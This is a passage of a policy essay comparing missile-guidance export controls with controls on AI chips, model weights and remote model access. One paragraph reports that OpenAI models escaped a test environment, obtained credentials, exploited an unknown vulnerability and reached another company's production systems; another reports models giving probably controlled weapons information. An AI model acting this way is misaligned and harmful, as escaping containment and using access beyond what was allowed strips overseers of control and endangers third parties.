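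Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the department can make the same legal claim again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

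The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce a clearer power to regulate remote access alongside exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and in August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee. The power would apply when a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, and the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

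Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. The bill shows what many House members believed in 2026, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because lawmakers also pass bills to remove doubt about what existing law covers. The bill would make a letter like the one in June much easier to defend, but Commerce would still have to explain why use by every foreign person, including those in allied countries, posed a serious risk.

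China has so far avoided the problem. Its draft list leaves out access through websites and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company would not have to check every user's nationality.

### When the answer itself is controlled

A model's answer can be controlled technology even if access to the model is not an export. American law defines controlled technical information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. If a user abroad asks for help designing the guidance for a listed missile, a reply that repeats a navigation textbook is public information, but the model could also work out something unpublished that is required for that missile, and that reply could need a licence.

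Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce export-controlled information. The institute worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items belonged on the munitions list. They asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get round any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the results show that the legal problem exists but don't measure how much a weapons programme would gain.

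The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, since the foreign user is the recipient. The 2009 opinion on rented computing seems to conflict with this, because the bureau did not regard the provider as the exporter of a customer's results. But that customer supplied both the program and the data, while a chatbot's user may supply only a question and get the know-how from the company's model, so the article's argument is stronger. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

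The exclusion for published information is of limited help because a model can combine scattered public facts into something that no source contains. A reply to one person is also not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

Checking each answer against the rules would be close to impossible. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. If a service received 100,000 engineering questions a day and each took only an hour to classify, it would need 12,500 experts working eight-hour days. Refusing every question about a controlled subject would be simpler, but it would make the model much less useful to civil engineers and students, who could turn to Chinese models instead. The article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser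 ones for the rest. That seems sensible, though neither department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

This theory would have given Commerce a way around the word "release", since the company plainly releases an answer to the user. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such outputs. But the June letter didn't use the theory. It named two models rather than a kind of answer, so it also stopped people from using Fable to draft contracts.

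### Withdrawing a model after delivery

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export rules assume an item moves once from one party to another, whereas a model reached over the internet is available continuously. A licensing officer who approves the sale of a gyroscope has to predict what the buyer will do with it. After the sale, the maker can't switch it off and usually never learns where it went. Dozens of the guidance parts that Iraq bought in 1995 are still missing.

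Anthropic, by contrast, cut off its users within hours. A company that runs a model can also limit the number of questions an account asks, block a subject or ask a suspicious customer for identification. It can keep a record of use and produce figures like Anthropic's for the Alibaba accounts, which no gyroscope maker could do. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. With controls like these, officials could approve a customer and change their minds later, much as happened with the list of approved organisations in the second letter.

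But logs show only what an account did, not who was behind it, and judging by the 25,000 fraudulent accounts, a determined company can get plenty of them. A provider also can't take back answers it has already given, so someone who has saved millions of them can go on training a rival model after losing access.

Being able to switch a model off also makes it tempting to cut off too many users. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no standard process for judging the security risks of leading models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. In June, the approved organisations, which Anthropic described as operating and defending critical infrastructure, lost access to Mythos for two weeks along with everyone else.

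Foreign customers noticed how easily they could lose access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. The see-through rule raised the same worry about American parts. Customers worried about losing a service can also download an open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

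## How far does the comparison between guidance technology and general AI hold?

The comparison holds well for AI chips but poorly for model weights. Access to a running model has no real counterpart in guidance technology, though that difference mostly helps the regulator. Six properties largely explain where the comparison holds and where it fails.

| Property | Guidance parts | AI chips | Model weights | Model access |
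|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | High, because a factory has to build and calibrate each unit | High, because production needs an advanced factory | Almost nothing | Users get no copy, but their saved answers can help train a rival |
| Number of suppliers | Sixteen countries make controlled gyroscopes | One dominant designer and a few factories | A few developers for the best closed models, anyone with a copy for open ones | A few companies for closed models, anyone with enough hardware for open ones |
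| Can officials measure performance before export? | Yes, for sensors | Yes | Only with costly tests that experts dispute | As for weights, though the provider can go on testing |
| Can anyone observe the use afterwards? | Hardly ever | Large clusters are visible, but only the operator knows who uses them | No | Yes, though the user may lie about who they are |
| Breadth of civil use | Wide for sensors, narrow for complete guidance sets | Wide, mostly in data centres | Almost any office or laboratory task | As for weights |
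| Speed of improvement | Slow enough for one drift limit to outlast several types of gyroscope | TPP more than doubled from Nvidia's H100 to its B200 | Training efficiency improves about sixfold a year | As for weights, and the provider can replace the model overnight |

### What a leak costs

How easily something can be copied matters most, because it determines how much damage a leak does. Suppose a government stops nine out of ten attempts to get round its controls. If smugglers try to ship 300 gyroscopes, 30 get through, enough for ten missiles with three in each. If they try to ship 10,000 chips, 1,000 arrive, and the buyer has a tenth of the computing power it wanted. With model weights, one successful attempt can supply everyone who wants a copy. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A control on weights therefore has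 to be almost perfect, and controls on guidance parts were never close to perfect.

Stolen weights lose their value faster than stolen gyroscopes. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival could train an equally good model two years after the theft with about a thirty-sixth of the original computing power. The theft would then matter less if the controls were meant to protect a lead, but it would still matter if the model itself is dangerous.

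Chips, by contrast, have the advantage that very few companies can make them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The count doesn't include guidance parts, but the contrast with them is probably similar, since controlled gyroscopes come from sixteen countries.

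### Do the measurements predict harm?

A laboratory can measure both a gyroscope's drift and a chip's speed, but only drift is a good guide to the danger. A standard formula converts drift into metres of error, whoever built the missile. No such formula links a chip's total processing performance (TPP), or a model's test score, to the harm someone might do with it.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and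 the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. An official might reasonably approve the model's export after seeing only the first result but refuse it after seeing only the second.

Rapid improvement makes this worse. The change to the missile list's entry for satellite receivers took about 15 months to get from an experts' meeting into American law. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it falls about ninefold in that time.

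Access to an AI model is easier to supervise after delivery than guidance parts, because the provider keeps records and can cut a customer off. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order to Anthropic as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships", and the older regimes offer few lessons about controlling relationships.

### What the published comparisons examined

Most published comparisons start from nuclear weapons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how they were governed, and partly because they differ from one another. That is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but it might not find the closest one. Vermeer mentions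 the Missile Technology Control Regime only in a list of nuclear non-proliferation measures.

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by whether they pose security risks, whether they are dual-use, whether they are hard to develop and whether they involve physical assets that governments can control. Which of them is the best model for governing AI depends on how AI develops. If it stays expensive, dangerous and dependent on physical equipment, the nuclear model may be useful. If its risks are small, the internet's mostly private governance would suit it better. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to develop, genetic engineering may offer some lessons and encryption may serve as a warning.

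Encryption is the only one of the four where export control was the main tool. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s. Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited its spread, but determined users got it anyway. The controls also harmed American security because engineers wrote a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into technical standards. Researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to that practice in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

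Judged by Vermeer's four criteria, guidance technology poses security risks, is dual-use, and was hard to develop but has become easier, and governments can control its hardware much better than its software. AI arguably shares this combination, which none of Vermeer's four technologies has.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines what five international arrangements were for, what powers they had, who made the decisions and what happened when a state broke the rules. Four are nuclear, chemical or biological agreements, and the fifth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is the only export-control regime.

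Their main lesson is that agreements need inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and a secret Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people went undetected under it. The main lesson they take from Wassenaar is that consensus can lead to gridlock. One or two violations per agreement can show how an agreement fails, but not how often. The lesson about inspections also applies more to treaties that limit what a state does at home than to an export regime, whose members mostly promise to be careful about what they sell.

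Newer work has added few export-control cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a round table about nuclear lessons, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes Wassenaar as one of four models. It presents the shared, regularly updated lists as a strength but argues that a similar arrangement for AI would have to be much stronger, because Wassenaar has no inspectors and China is not a member.

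Woodward and Rogoyski use the precedents closest to guidance technology: encryption, satellite navigation and CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. They count the encryption controls as a failure, while *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists them as a success because they slowed the spread of encryption to hostile states. Vermeer's account is consistent with both views, since a control can slow most buyers but fail to slow the ones it was meant for.

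CoCom has a better reputation. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it worked "for all intents and purposes", although officials at the time complained constantly about enforcement and the United States was the only one of its 17 members to control re-exports. But CoCom's members agreed on who the adversary was, and they mostly restricted machinery, which AI chips resemble much more than model weights do.

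### One function or thousands

A guidance set steers a vehicle, whereas a general model can draft a contract, tutor a child or look for flaws in software. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make this breadth of use their first objection to nuclear analogies in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers. They think such analogies focus too much on weapons, when most uses of AI will be commercial or will support military decisions without being weapons.

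One reply is that older technologies didn't come with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses either. Gyroscopes, for example, have more than one purpose. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where the line was, and that governments settled it by negotiation.

This reply is only partly convincing. Most civil users of gyroscopes need far less accuracy than a missile does, so a performance threshold spares nearly all of them. The main exception is aviation, where officials can recognise the civil use. But the best civil customers for AI, such as hospitals, engineering firms and software companies, often want the most capable model they can get, so a threshold set at the frontier would affect them first. A model that finds software flaws also does the same work for a company repairing its systems as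 for an attacker trying to break in.

Generality is therefore a serious problem for any control based on what a model can do, but less of one for controls based on who the customer is or how much computing power they buy.

### Dangers that never cross a border

The June 2026 letter required a licence before a Canadian lawyer could use Anthropic's models, but not before an American criminal could. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, which people can launch from inside the United States as well as from abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes such measures to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves the government to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions".

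The model's own behaviour is even further from anything export officials have dealt with. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI hadn't exported anything, so a licensing officer would have had nothing to review.

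Defenders of export control can answer that it was never meant to solve every problem. The missile regime does not address accidents at its members' own test ranges, but nobody thinks guidance sets should therefore be sold without restriction. Chip controls also limit how many organisations can train and test models like these.

Belfield's more ambitious answer is to use exports to spread domestic regulation. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This would give importing countries a strong reason to regulate. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips and is home to many of the leading developers, so regulation there would still depend on Congress acting for its own reasons.

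### Do the suppliers want the same thing?

The seven governments that founded the missile regime were allies worried about the same buyers, but the United States and China are rivals, and each fears the other's AI more than almost anyone else's. According to Hatz, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

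In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager said he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered very important for their security and for which they had no military substitute. The START treaties do not contradict this, because they capped the number of American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons without ending their development.

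Recent evidence mostly supports the pessimists. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently, and that the Chinese side focuses on matters such as American chip restrictions and content rules. Fudan University scholars think the United States is moving towards a worldwide licensing system in which other countries need White House approval to build their own AI. Joining a regime doesn't by itself create trust either. According to *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Russia has reportedly used information shared among Wassenaar's members to gather intelligence. Even the missile regime's original consensus is weakening, as CSIS now describes the targeted spread of American missiles as "part of the solution".

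But a supplier regime needs the agreement of suppliers, not of the buyers they refuse. CoCom's members restricted exports to the Soviet Union without its consent. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can likewise restrict the most advanced chips without China's agreement, as long as Chinese factories can't match them. But China is a leading supplier of model weights, so a group of countries that excluded it couldn't keep capable models scarce, however well its members cooperated.

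The two governments might still agree on something narrower, such as keeping the best tools for cyberattacks away from criminals, since neither gains much if a ransomware gang has a frontier model. Such an agreement would resemble the missile regime more than CoCom, because it would be directed at third parties.

### Does refusal create competitors?

India built its own guidance industry after suppliers refused to sell to it, and Huawei is trying to do the same with AI chips. Countries may build their own technology even when a supplier has not refused. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems. Those systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own even though it was a long-standing American ally.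 Woodward and Rogoyski expect the June 2026 order to have a similar effect.

An essay in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of the usage among its top models in 2026. The essay suggests that the chip controls may have eroded the American lead they were meant to preserve.

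The figures show that Chinese models have become popular, but not that export controls are the cause. Developers who use a routing service often want a low price, and would probably have welcomed cheap, capable models even without the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, which a shortage of chips may well have encouraged. It also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The controls may have had both effects, and nobody has a good estimate of which is larger.

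Suppliers can also move to countries with weaker controls. The Atlantic Council compares controls on AI access with those on spyware, which Wassenaar's members added to their control list in 2013. Some states never joined Wassenaar and others enforced its rules loosely, so vendors relocated when one country tightened its controls. A small company that hosts open-weight models can relocate much more quickly than a chip factory.

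Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the important question is how it uses that time. The satellite systems support this view. Galileo began offering services only in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the civil GPS signal. But a substitute for an AI model may take only months to develop, particularly if its developers can build on open weights.

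### The hardest case for each side

Someone who rejects the analogy entirely could argue that guidance controls depend on the work needed to turn an ordinary product into a weapon. A gyroscope becomes dangerous only after a buyer with a missile programme combines it with an engine, an airframe and a warhead. Officials can look for that programme, and the buyer may fail even after obtaining the gyroscope. A general model is already finished when it leaves the developer, and the first person to misuse it may be an ordinary subscriber. On this view, only the lessons about chips apply to AI, and they could have come from any scarce industrial good, such as machine tools.

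That argument is very strong for weights, but it goes too far in dismissing everything else. Guidance controls also cover software, training and published code, and their failures in those areas are informative. Hatz similarly argues that nuclear history is useful even when it shows that a policy wouldn't work for AI.

The best case for comparing guidance technology with AI comes from Horowitz and Kahn's criticism of the nuclear analogy. They say that AI is general while nuclear technology is mostly about weapons, that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that AI's value rises gradually while a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Guidance technology resembles AI on all three points. Its sensors have a huge civil market. Builders can replace a good gyroscope with a cheap one and a satellite receiver. Every improvement in accuracy is worth something, and no single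 purchase changes a country's position overnight. Published autopilot code is also a precedent for open weights, for which Hatz's review finds no direct nuclear parallel.

Guidance technology is therefore probably the closer comparison, but also the less encouraging one. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one gave them up. The number of states with cruise missiles rose by twenty between the start of the missile regime and 2021.
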